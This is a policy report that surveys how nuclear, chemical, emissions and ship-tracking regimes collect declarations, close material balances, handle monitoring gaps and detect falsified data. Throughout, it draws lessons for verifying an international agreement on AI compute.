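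This is a coarser version of the IAEA's transit matching. The OPCW compares only yearly totals, so it can see that 15 tonnes are in dispute but not which shipment caused the difference. It also learns of discrepancies late, because a sale in January 2025 need not appear in a declaration until March 2026. Annual trade totals for chips would have both weaknesses. States could avoid them by reporting serial numbers soon after each sale. Tanzman and Kellman add that if many states file late or inaccurate returns, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise".

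The Secretariat, which sees states' full declarations, also uses SIX to send redacted copies to 35 states twice a year. The same arrangement could make compute declarations easier for rivals to accept. A state might give an inspectorate the location and chip count of every data center, while its rival received only national totals. The rival would then have to trust the inspectorate's checks, because it could not repeat them from the totals.

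### Electronic filing by companies

Companies file with their own governments before the information reaches the OPCW in The Hague. In the United States, they file with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is part of the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14110 told the same department to collect reports on large computing clusters. Companies can mail signed forms or file online through a system called Web-DESI, according to the bureau's *Declaration and Report*. Web-DESI lets staff save a return and finish it later. Users must obtain certification before they start, presumably so that the bureau knows who is filing.

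Britain has a similar website, where the government places partly pre-filled forms in each company's online account. The national authority receives each completed form as soon as the company submits it. The delay comes afterwards, while the authority assembles the national declaration. Britain's declaration for 2024 reached the OPCW on 18 March 2025, and the American one arrived in parts on 17 and 28 March.

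## Near-real-time accounting at plutonium plants

The IAEA and the OPCW mostly work from declarations that are weeks or months old. The IAEA considers that too slow for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. *Cost Effective Process Monitoring using UV-VIS-NIR Spectroscopy* (Cipiti, McDaniel and colleagues) gives the IAEA's goal as detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within 30 days. The IAEA calls this amount, enough for one bomb, a "significant quantity". Near-real-time accounting is an attempt to meet this goal by drawing up a balance of the plutonium every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running.

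A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium from the uranium and waste in tall columns. Evaporators then concentrate the plutonium solution, which collects in product tanks. Staff can't count plutonium in solution, so they measure the volume in a tank, have a laboratory find the concentration in a sample, and multiply the two. Each measurement has a small error, and at a large plant these errors can add up to many bombs' worth of plutonium.

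### Why one balance a year fails

Written out in full, the yearly calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF) is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

All four terms contain measurement errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

Here σ is the standard deviation of MUF, or roughly the size of a typical error. Before the yearly count, the operator drains the process into a few tanks it can measure well, so most of σ comes from errors in measuring the year's receipts and shipments.

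Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a combined measurement error of 1%, so σ is 80 kg. If the inspectorate accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it sets the alarm threshold for MUF at 1.645σ, or 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF below the threshold as above it. To be caught 95% of the time, a loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ, for a total of about 3.3σ, or 264 kg.

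That is 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

Better instruments reduce σ, but repeating measurements with the same instruments has a limited effect. Random errors vary between measurements and partly cancel out, while systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated tank, are the same every time and accumulate. Cipiti and colleagues modelled a plant loosely based on Rokkasho, in northern Japan, where a new batch of dissolved fuel reaches the input tank every 36 hours. They assumed a random error of 0.8% and a systematic error of 0.5% at that tank. In 200 days of operation, the 8,000 kg would arrive in about 133 batches of 60 kg. The random errors would add up to only 5 or 6 kg over the year, but the systematic error would come to 40 kg.

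With the assumed 0.3% systematic error at the plutonium product tank, σ is about 47 kg, well below 80 kg. A loss would still have to reach about 150 kg to be caught 95% of the time.

### Closing the balance while the plant runs

In ten days of operation, the same plant takes in about 400 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is only 4 kg. Closing a balance every ten days therefore avoids most of the error from a year's flows. But no operator could drain the plant three times a month, so near-real-time accounting requires measuring the stock while solution is still moving.

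The operator chooses a cut-off time, preferably when most of the plutonium is in calibrated tanks. Staff record the level and density of the solution in each tank at that moment and take samples. They estimate how much plutonium is in the columns, evaporators and pipes, which they cannot sample. They then calculate MUF with the same equation as before and examine it together with the earlier results.

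The estimates matter less when most of the plutonium is in tanks that the operator measures. Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, describes a design for a plant that would process 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. It would hold about 555 kg at any time, with 525 kg in about 25 tanks that the operator would have to measure anyway and only 30 kg in the columns and other equipment. Experts from Japan, the United States and West Germany at the workshop assumed that this 30 kg either stayed constant or varied by up to 10%, or 3 kg. If it varied much more at a real plant, the method would be less sensitive.

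Shorter balances help most in the part of the plant where the stock is small compared with the flow. In *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) calculated the chance that a single balance would detect the loss of 8 kg at a 5% false-alarm rate. They based their calculations on a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

| Length of balance | Separations area | Storage area holding 9.9 tonnes |
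|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% | 26% |
| 30 days | 82% | 24% |
| 180 days | 25% | 17% |
| 360 days | 20% | 13% |

In the separations area, weekly balances raise the chance of detection from poor to excellent. They make little difference in the storage area, because most of the error there comes from measuring the 9.9-tonne stock, and that error is as large after a week as after a year. Hakkila and colleagues recommended storing less plutonium. With only 1 tonne in the storage area, the chance of detection with weekly balances rose to 99%.

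These percentages are probably optimistic. The 20% for a yearly balance implies a σ of about 10 kg, far below the 47 or 80 kg calculated above. The study also assumed that inspectors could measure as well as the operator and that nobody had falsified the inspectors' data. But the pattern should hold at any plant where errors in measuring the flows are the main source of uncertainty.

### Testing a series of balances

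Frequent balances create a new difficulty, which is false alarms. If the operator closes 36 balances a year and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is about 84%. To bring the yearly figure back to 5%, the inspectorate would have to raise the threshold for each balance from about 1.6σ to about 3σ, and would then miss more of the small losses. (Both figures treat the balances as independent, which they are not quite, since each closing stock is also the next opening stock.)

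Statisticians therefore designed tests that use the whole series of results. The simplest is cumulative MUF, the running total of all the balances so far. If 2 kg disappears in every period, no single balance will look alarming, but after ten periods the total should be around 20 kg. When the balances are added together, all the intermediate stocks cancel out:

cumulative MUF = first opening stock + all receipts − all shipments − latest closing stock

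This is the equation for one long balance. Errors in the intermediate stocks cancel out, but errors in the flows accumulate, so by the end of the year cumulative MUF has the same weakness as the yearly count.

Page's test limits the build-up by starting again when there is no sign of a loss. After each balance it updates a score T:

new T = old T + MUF − k, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance k is a small amount that the test deducts from each balance. Suppose k is 1 kg, the alarm is set at 10 kg, and five successive balances are 2, −4, 5, 6 and 4 kg. The score goes 1, 0, 4, 9, 12, and the alarm sounds at the fifth balance, although no single balance was above 6 kg.

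Standardised residuals deal with systematic error more directly. The test predicts each MUF from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. If a faulty instrument has added 3 kg to every balance for months, the prediction will be close to 3 kg, and only a difference from that will count towards an alarm. The running total of the residuals shows whether something has changed.

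The workshop tried eight basic tests, some in more than one version, on 24 simulated losses. In each case, one of two versions of the residuals test matched or beat every other test. More recently, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues, in *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, also expected residuals to be relatively sensitive, based on simulations of a large fuel plant. In 1995 researchers compared eight sequential tests on simulated data for Rokkasho itself. They used the planned flows to estimate the stock in each vessel, then worked out how the errors in successive balances were related.

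### Why slow losses remain hard

The workshop's results also depended heavily on measurement quality. In one case, about 30 kg disappeared over ten balance periods, starting in the eleventh, and a version of Page's test detected the loss 91% of the time. When the workshop made the errors in the flow measurements 5.5 times as large, the detection rate fell to 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate, so the test was useless for detecting that loss.

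The residuals test held up much better against larger errors, but it needs a period without losses for comparison. With the larger errors, its one-sided version caught 92% of the losses that began in the eleventh period but only 10% of identical losses that began in the first. A loss present since the first balance looks the same as a faulty instrument. The two-sided version could still catch such a loss if it later stopped, because the stop was a change, but neither version could find a loss that never stopped.

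This is a general limit on learning about a plant from its own history. An inspector can overcome it only with information from outside the series, for example by recalibrating a tank or measuring a sample with a different method.

More frequent balances can make slow losses harder to find. The residuals test had a probability above 95% of detecting a 30 kg loss spread over 10 to 30 days. When the same loss took 40 to 200 days, the probability ranged from about 25% with daily balances to 78% with ten-day balances, probably because one day's loss is tiny compared with the error in measuring the stock. The best interval therefore depends on which kind of loss most concerns the inspectorate.

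The front of the plant is another weak point. Cipiti notes in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems* that existing plants do not measure the plutonium in fuel before it reaches the input tank, but rely on the power station's calculation of how much it contains. This part of a large plant may hold up to 150 kg of plutonium, so a 5% error is about 8 kg. In Cipiti's simulations, even a new instrument accurate to 1% would detect an 8 kg loss only if the thief took it all within about 320 hours, or two weeks.

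Plants can also use the flow, level and weight readings that operators already record throughout the plant to control the process. Software can use these readings to balance the total amount of liquid in each vessel. Cipiti puts their error at close to 0.1%. In one simulation, 8 kg of plutonium was removed over 1,600 hours, and a balance every four hours detected the removal before half of the 8 kg was gone. But someone who replaced the stolen solution with the same amount of a harmless chemical would leave the liquid balance unchanged, so the plant would still have to measure the plutonium itself.

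### Tokai and Rokkasho

Japan has the longest experience of near-real-time accounting under IAEA inspection. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that researchers began studying it in 1978 at the Tokai plant, which could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. They say the plant adopted it in 1991. Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, gives the date as 2000, which may be when a later version was adopted. According to Richet, the IAEA also introduced it at three neighbouring plutonium facilities in 1999, 2007 and 2014.

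At Tokai the method let inspectors assess the monthly MUF more quickly, but they found the software awkward, and someone regularly had to interpret the results and follow them up. The operator also lacked reliable estimates of its own measurement errors, so nobody could say whether a MUF of 3 kg was large. The plant was old and only partly digital, so its instruments could not send data straight to the accounting office. Staff gave inspectors the figures on diskettes.

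Rokkasho was a much bigger challenge, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Once a year the operator drains the process for a full physical inventory of uranium and plutonium. There is also a monthly interim inventory of plutonium only, and a shorter check about every ten days. The ten-day checks are needed partly because the plant's sampling system can draw from only a few vessels at once. Inspectors could not collect enough samples at a single monthly cut-off, so they had to take fewer samples more often.

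Plants that use near-real-time accounting still take a yearly inventory. Cipiti explains that they need to drain and flush the process to detect losses with low uncertainty, even though this halts production and may happen months after a loss. He hopes that better monitoring might make the shutdown unnecessary, but leaves that to future work. The frequent balances give earlier warning, and the yearly count corrects the estimates they rely on.

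Even the combination did not meet the IAEA's goal. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that an international group of experts recognised that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity in time. Continuous process monitoring therefore became the main safeguards measure at Rokkasho, used to confirm that the plant is running as the operator says it is. Instruments follow the solution from tank to tank, and inspectors compare the flow of neptunium, another element in spent fuel, with the operator's declarations.

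Such readings can be useful even when they come from the operator's own instruments. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied readings by hand from paper charts for 25 tanks. They had no proof that the charts were genuine, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying several charts to agree with one another would have taken the operator a great deal of effort.

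Monitoring at Rokkasho is expensive. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. The IAEA shares many of the systems with the Japanese authorities or the operator, and most of these were originally designed with few or no safeguards against tampering. Adding those safeguards later raised the cost considerably. The IAEA also started work on its data software too late, which forced costly changes to the format of the operator's declarations. Even with all these systems, Ehinger and Johnson consider the observations of well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

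Nobody yet knows how well the system will perform in commercial operation, because Rokkasho has not opened. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The government says this has not changed, but the governor of Aomori, where the plant is, says completion "will definitely be delayed". In June 2026, JNFL finished explaining its design to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and expected to take another three to four months to prepare an amended application, according to JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026). It was still working on the application on 7 September, when the NRA told it to continue, according to the NRA's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026).

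The operator of the Rokkasho plant plans to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in the financial year 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The 2030 rate corresponds to 400 tonnes of fuel a year, half the capacity for which the IAEA began planning in 1987. Until the plant reaches that rate, the case for near-real-time accounting at this scale rests largely on simulations and experience at smaller plants.

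### The leak at THORP

THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, also used near-real-time accounting. According to Cipiti, it took complete inventories whenever the process allowed. Even so, in 2004–05 dissolved fuel leaked inside the plant for months before anyone acted on discrepancies in the accounts.

This was an accident, not a theft, but it shows a problem that better statistics cannot fix. A test can raise an alarm within days, but the alarm is useless until somebody investigates it. Staff at any large plant see discrepancies all the time, and because most come from measurement errors, they naturally assume the next one does too. More frequent balances give them more practice in explaining discrepancies away. An agreement that relies on frequent data should therefore specify who must investigate an alarm, how soon, and when the inspectorate must be told.

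The same balance would have an advantage with chips because they are counted in whole numbers, so even a small discrepancy would need an explanation other than measurement error.

### Mailbox declarations and short-notice visits

However often an operator reports, inspectors need some assurance that it is not adjusting its figures to match what the inspectors already know. At Rokkasho, neither the operator nor the state should normally see the IAEA's measurements until the operator has made its declaration. Otherwise the operator could copy the IAEA's figures, and the comparison would be worthless. The operator therefore has to work quickly, since a slow declaration delays everything that follows.

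Mailbox declarations apply this idea at plants that make nuclear fuel. Material enters and leaves such a plant all the time, and keeping an inspector there to check every movement would be expensive. Instead, the operator files each day's movements in a locked record, the mailbox, before it knows whether an inspector will come, and it cannot change the record afterwards. Inspectors visit on randomly chosen days at short notice, open the mailbox and compare its contents with what is in the plant.

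The mailbox and the visits are both necessary. Without the mailbox, an operator that heard an inspector was coming could correct its books first. It could also file false figures every day without risk if inspectors never visited. Inspectors have to arrive soon enough after a filing that the declared material is still there.

The number of visits needed depends on how often the operator cheats. If it falsifies a fraction f of its daily entries, and inspectors make n random visits that would each expose a false entry for that day, the chance of catching it at least once is

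1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With one false entry in ten and twelve visits a year, the chance of detection is about 72%. With a single false entry in 250 working days, it is about 5%. Random visits are good at deterring an operator that has to cheat repeatedly, for example by removing a little material every week, but poor at catching a single large theft. Near-real-time balances have roughly the opposite strengths, which is a good reason to use both.

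The plan for Rokkasho also included short-notice visits. Inspectors can arrive to watch an operation, take a measurement or draw a sample, and so check that the automatic instruments are accurate. This requires the operator to keep the relevant records ready at all times. The sampling system again limits the value of these visits, because staff have to schedule samples well in advance. If the operator knows which tank inspectors will sample next week, the check loses much of the unpredictability that makes it useful.

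## Continuous emissions monitoring at US power plants

Any automatic data feed will sometimes fail, so an agreement that relied on one would need a rule for periods when no data arrive. US power plants have had such a rule since the 1990s. Instruments in their chimneys measure pollution continuously, and when one fails, the operator must report an estimate instead. The estimate becomes less favourable to the operator the longer the fault lasts.

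### Why trading needed a figure for every unit

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. The program caps the total sulfur dioxide (SO2) from most large fossil-fuel power plants in the contiguous United States. EPA issues a limited number of allowances, each covering one ton, and once a year deducts one from a plant's account for every ton the plant emitted. Utilities receive most of the allowances directly, and EPA auctions the remaining 2.8% to any bidder (EPA, 2026). A plant that cuts its emissions cheaply can sell its spare allowances to a plant where cuts cost more.

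Emissions trading requires an exact figure for each plant's emissions, whereas an inspector enforcing an ordinary limit only has to know whether a plant is above or below it. If a plant emits 10,000 tons and reports 9,000, it gains 1,000 allowances that it can sell to someone else, who will then emit another 1,000 tons. EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, the agency's 2025 case for continuing to collect the data, states that EPA can enforce the trading only if it has accurate figures for each unit (a single boiler or turbine). Enforcing an agreement that capped each state's use of compute would also require accurate figures, whereas a ban on data centers above a certain size could be enforced with less precise ones.

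### From the stack to the quarterly report

The monitoring rule is Part 75 of title 40 of the federal regulations. A coal-fired unit usually has one instrument in the stack that measures the concentration of SO2 and another that measures the flow of gas. The plant's computer records a value from each for every hour and multiplies them:

pounds of SO2 per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration (parts per million) × flow (cubic feet per hour)

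A unit whose stack gas contains 400 parts per million of sulfur dioxide and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour emits just under 4,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide, or about 2 tons, every hour. Other instruments measure nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon dioxide.

Only about 460 units have the full set of instruments. Another 2,324, which burn gas or oil, have a stack monitor for NOx, and their operators calculate SO2 from fuel use. For about 150 units with very low emissions, operators multiply operating data by an assumed emission rate. A compute agreement could similarly exempt small data centers from installing instruments and assume that their chips run at a fixed level.

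Operators must test the monitors regularly. Every day they feed in gas of a known concentration and check the reading, and every quarter they repeat this at several concentrations. Once or twice a year a testing team, usually from an outside contractor, measures the stack gas with its own equipment by a standard reference method. If the plant's monitor reads low on average, the operator must scale its later readings up, but may not scale them down if the monitor reads high. If a monitor fails a test, its data are invalid until it passes. In 2011 EPA also began programmes to check the calibration gases and the competence of the testers, according to EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*.

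The data are hourly, but operators send them to EPA only once a quarter, so a reading from 1 January is at least three months old when it arrives. The law requires a report every six months, but an advisory committee of industry, states and environmental groups recommended quarterly reports. Quarterly reporting is fast enough because the cap applies to total annual emissions, but it would be too slow for an agreement meant to stop a training run before it finished.

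Before submitting a report, the operator runs it through EPA software that makes more than 1,000 automated checks. Field audits are much rarer. EPA expects to carry out no more than five a year, and each state or local permitting authority no more than ten. If fifty authorities each did ten, they would audit about one unit in six each year.

The public can also check for errors, because the law bars EPA from keeping emissions data confidential and the agency publishes them every quarter. Rival states would be unlikely to agree to publish hourly data on their data centers, so a compute agreement would have to do without this public scrutiny.

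The plant's designated representative must certify each quarterly report. This named person acts for all the plant's owners and can be fined or imprisoned for a knowingly false statement. Regulators still require this personal certification after thirty years of automatic measurement, which is relevant to whether a treaty could do without one.

### Filling gaps with unfavourable values

If an operator could leave faulty hours blank, or fill them with zeros, it would gain from a broken monitor. Part 75 prevents this by prescribing a substitute value for each missing hour. The value depends on the length of the outage and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of operating hours with valid data over roughly the past year of operation. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from the government's online text of federal regulations, gives these values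 for SO2 concentration:

| Monitor availability | Short outage | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
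| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same |

The maximum potential concentration is the highest the unit could plausibly produce. The procedures for gas flow and NOx have the same tiers, but they use data from the previous 2,160 valid hours, mostly from those when the unit was running at a similar load. A plant with a scrubber, which removes SO2 from the gas, may use a lower value in the bottom two rows if it can show that the scrubber was working during the outage.

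An operator can still gain from a short gap in monitoring. If a plant with a good record burned dirtier coal for 20 hours while its monitor was off, it would report the average of the clean hours on either side. A plant running continuously for a year at 95% monitor availability could miss up to 438 hours of data, all in gaps of a day or less, without triggering the harsher substitute values. Only substituting the maximum potential value removes any possible gain, because real emissions cannot exceed it. But applying that value to every brief fault would heavily penalize honest operators for ordinary maintenance.

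### What a failed monitor costs the operator

In this example, the unit that emits 2 tons an hour at 400 parts per million loses its SO2 monitor for 100 hours, while its flow monitor keeps working. It emits 200 tons during the outage. Over the last 720 valid hours, its 90th percentile concentration was 480 parts per million, its 95th was 520 and its highest was 600. Its maximum potential concentration is 2,000. The last column prices the extra tons at $66.05 each, the clearing price in EPA's *1996 SO2 Allowance Auction*.

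| Monitor availability | Tons reported | Extra tons | Cost of extra allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 240 | 40 | $2,600 |
| 90% to 95% | 260 | 60 | $4,000 |
| 80% to 90% | 300 | 100 | $6,600 |
| Below 80% | 1,000 | 800 | $53,000 |

The operator pays for pollution it never emitted, and pays about twenty times as much if its monitor has a poor availability record. Availability is measured over about a year, so a long outage in spring makes another in autumn more expensive. The same substitute value applies whatever caused the outage, so EPA does not have to prove that anyone switched the monitor off.

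But the cost depends on the price of an allowance, and SO2 allowances are now nearly worthless. In EPA's *2024 SO2 Allowance Auction*, one bidder bought all 125,000 current allowances for $2,500, or two cents each. The price fell to one cent in EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*. At that price, the 800 extra tons would cost $8.

Missing NOx data can still be expensive. Many plants also belong to trading programs under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which limits pollution that drifts into other states, and the same quarterly report serves both. Allowances for NOx in the summer ozone season traded at $800 to $900 in 2025, according to Xpansiv's *CSAPR Seasonal NOx Market Report* (2026). At the midpoint, 100 extra tons would cost $85,000.

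Gaps in the monitoring data are rare. EPA (2021) examined about 181 million hourly values from 3,963 units for 2015 to 2019 and found that operators had measured 99.4% of them and used substitute values for the rest. About 42% of the substitutes were of the kinds most likely to overstate emissions, so operators did have to use the unfavorable values. These figures don't show how much the substitution rule contributed to the monitors' reliability, since the plants were also legally required to run them.

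### Compliance, costs and recent rule changes

A plant that emits more tons than it has allowances for owes a penalty even if EPA doesn't demand it. The penalty began at $2,000 a ton and rises with inflation. EPA (2025) put it at $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. If the plant in the example had no allowances for its 800 extra tons in 2025, it would owe about $4 million. It would also have to offset the excess. J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025) reproduces the rules.

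Power plants almost never pay penalties for noncompliance. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) reports 100% compliance in 2022 with both the Acid Rain Program and the cross-state programs, and SO2 emissions 93% below their 1995 level. The compliance rate is weak evidence that the data are accurate, because EPA calculates it from the plants' own reports, and complying with the SO2 cap is easy when allowances cost a cent. The fall in emissions is more impressive, though cheaper gas and other regulations contributed to it.

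For a unit with the full set of instruments, EPA's estimates of labour, maintenance and equipment add up to about $111,000 a year, plus roughly $10,000 for preparing the reports. Monitoring costs all operators together about $285 million a year, and the largest item is testing and maintaining the instruments. EPA spends about $1.3 million a year on reviewing the reports and auditing, plus $2.5 million on the data system, so the companies bear nearly all the cost.

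Part 75 appears not to have changed in 2025 or 2026, and the missing-data tiers were still in force in August 2026. The last amendment on EPA's list was a temporary one in April 2020, when the pandemic kept testing teams out of plants. It let operators who missed a test for that reason keep reporting measured values instead of substitutes until October 2020.

EPA has loosened other monitoring rules. In February 2026, its rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants (EPA 2026) repealed a 2024 requirement for continuous monitors of filterable particulate matter (particles that a filter can catch), according to J. J. Keller's *EPA repeals stricter Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*. EPA has also proposed to rescind its separate greenhouse gas reporting program, and it moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March to October 2026, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse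 Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*. A treaty that relied on data from a domestic program would be vulnerable to changes like these.

### China's monitors and the view from space

China's experience suggests that good instruments are not enough. 14,410 Chinese firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites from the end of 2013, so their data arrived much faster than the American data. In July 2014 the SO2 limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in populous, heavily polluted "key regions".

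Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the monitors against a NASA satellite that measures SO2 in the air. They had monitor data for 256 plants in four provinces. For the comparison they used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres, so that the satellite would mostly measure SO2 from that plant and not its neighbours.

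Outside the key regions, SO2 fell by 32.5% after the deadline according to the monitors and by 20.8% according to the satellite. When the researchers kept only the most isolated plants, both figures were about 27%. In the key regions the monitors showed a fall of 51%, but the satellite showed no change. (These are logarithmic changes. In ordinary terms the 51% is a fall of about 40%.)

The obvious explanation is that some plants facing the toughest limit falsified their data or left out bad hours. Records of missing data support this. In the key regions, plants that reported trouble with their pollution controls and then sent no data for an average of 19 days reported much better compliance once their data resumed. Elsewhere, compliance changed little after such gaps. In the United States, a 19-day gap would have lowered the availability of a monitor with no other gaps to just below 95%,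 and the operator would have had to fill nearly all of the gap with high values.

Karplus and colleagues considered other explanations. They found no sign that nearby factories had increased emissions enough to hide a real fall. They could not rule out that plants had moved production to dirtier boilers without monitors, which would make the data correct but incomplete. The sample for the key regions was also small, probably seven or eight plants judging by the number of monthly observations, and the 51% estimate has a standard error of 24 points. The study is therefore good evidence of a problem in the key regions but a poor measure of its size. Many plants there openly reported exceeding the new limit, so cheating was not universal.

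Karplus and colleagues note that penalties in China had historically been lower for falsifying data than for exceeding the standard, so a plant that could not meet the limit was better off falsifying its data. Early regulations also did not tell officials how to identify falsified data. An American plant in the same position could buy allowances, a legal option that a Chinese plant lacked.

The study's data end in July 2016. Under a judicial interpretation in force from January 2017, major polluters in China that falsify automatic monitoring data while discharging pollutants such as SO2 can face criminal charges. In 2018 a court in Shanxi province convicted 16 people, including the former head of the environmental bureau in the city of Linfen, of interfering with the city's air-quality monitors. The government owned those monitors, which measured the city's air rather than emissions from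 a chimney. The case is a warning for treaties because the official responsible for the data had a reason to want better readings.

Neither the study nor the court case shows that American plants report honestly, and Karplus and colleagues tested none of them. The Chinese plants had hourly data, automatic uploads and public websites, but these did not prevent the discrepancy. The penalty for false data did not exceed the gain from it, and only a measurement outside the plants' control exposed the problem.

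### How much a treaty could copy

EPA has authority over the companies it regulates, which need permits to operate and can face fines or court action. An inspectorate has no such power over a state. The national authority could still fine or prosecute a data center company that tampered with its feed, but it would have little reason to if the false figures suited the government.

The substitution rule is easier to transfer, because the recipient can apply it without a court or the other side's cooperation. Suppose an agreement capped the total chip-hours a state could use in a year, and a site with 50,000 chips that normally ran at 60% load stopped reporting for 100 hours. The inspectorate could count 3 million chip-hours at the normal load or 5 million at full load. If it counted 5 million, the state would gain nothing by secretly running the site at full load. An inspector would have to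 count the 50,000 chips, however, because any undeclared chips in the building could push actual use above 5 million.

The substitution rule works only if a higher number is bad for whoever reports it. Under a cap, the extra 2 million chip-hours would use up part of the state's quota. If the agreement only required states to report their compute, a high estimate would not harm them, much as extra tons of SO2 matter little to a power plant when each costs a cent. Some governments might even welcome a high estimate because it would make them look stronger than they are. Ship tracking has no substitution rule, so a vessel that stops transmitting leaves a gap in the record.

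Negotiators would also have to choose their own grace period. A one-day gap hardly matters for an annual emissions cap, but 100,000 chips running for a day provide 2.4 million chip-hours, which might be enough for work that the agreement forbids. The grace period should be shorter than the time such work would take, and the total gap time each year should be limited so that a state could not spread the work across several short gaps.

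The parties to an agreement would also need a procedure for faults beyond anyone's control, such as an earthquake or a failure of the inspectorate's own servers. In 2020 EPA could suspend the harsh substitute values on its own. But rival states would suspect each other of inventing emergencies, so the agreement should specify who grants a waiver, what evidence a state must provide and when the waiver ends.

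## Ship tracking and vessels that stop transmitting

When a ship stops transmitting, maritime authorities have to judge whether the transmitter broke or the crew switched it off, and decide what the ship must do in the meantime. Nobody can fill the gap in the ship's track with a prescribed estimate, as power plants do for missing readings. An inspectorate would have to make the same decisions if a data center's feed stopped.

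### An open broadcast and a closed report

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds so that other ships can avoid them. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal, including companies with satellite receivers. The crew enters the ship's identity, so it can be wrong by accident or on purpose.

Vessel monitoring systems (VMS) are used to enforce fishing rules. A unit on the boat sends its position to the authorities of the country whose flag the boat flies, usually by satellite and typically every hour or two. The public cannot see the data, and the unit would be harder for the crew to alter.

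A regulation under the SOLAS convention on safety at sea requires certain ships to carry AIS. According to *AIS transponders*, a page from the UN's shipping agency, IMO, the requirement has applied since the end of 2004 to ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. These ships must keep AIS on at all times unless international rules protect their navigational information, and a flag state may exempt certain ships. International rules don't require fishing vessels, pleasure craft or warships to carry AIS, according to the Government of Canada's *Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?*, but national rules may require it. The European Union has required AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres since May 2014, according to a document held by CCSBT, the commission that manages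 southern bluefin tuna.

States and regional fisheries bodies impose VMS on their own fleets, and there is no single worldwide rule. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) requires a position at least every two hours, or every 30 minutes in and around areas with fishing restrictions. From July 2027 the normal interval will be 30 minutes, though states may allow an hour for boats fishing further out. Each unit has a serial number, and the master must not override the unit, cut its power or use it to send false data. A unit that loses its connection must keep recording positions and send them later. Boats under 12 metres may use mobile units, and being out of network range does not count as a failure for them.

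A compute feed would have to be closed, like VMS. AIS shows how hard it is to control data once anyone can receive them. In December 2004 an IMO committee condemned publishing AIS data online as a danger to ships and ports, but public tracking websites still show the data.

### Telling deliberate silence from poor reception

Most gaps in AIS data have innocent causes. Signals interfere with each other in crowded waters, ships move out of range of receivers on shore, and satellites pass overhead irregularly. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 for gaps that were probably deliberate.

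They first discarded every gap that poor reception could easily explain, leaving those that lasted at least 12 hours, began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, and occurred where satellites normally receive more than ten positions a day from each vessel. Of these, they kept only the gaps where receivers had picked up at least 14 positions from the vessel in the preceding 12 hours. If a clear signal in an area with good reception stops for half a day, somebody has probably switched off the transmitter.

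The method found 55,368 suspected disabling events by 5,269 vessels, and these hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of fishing vessel activity in the waters studied. The lower figure caps the events at two weeks, while the higher one includes them in full. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one such event.

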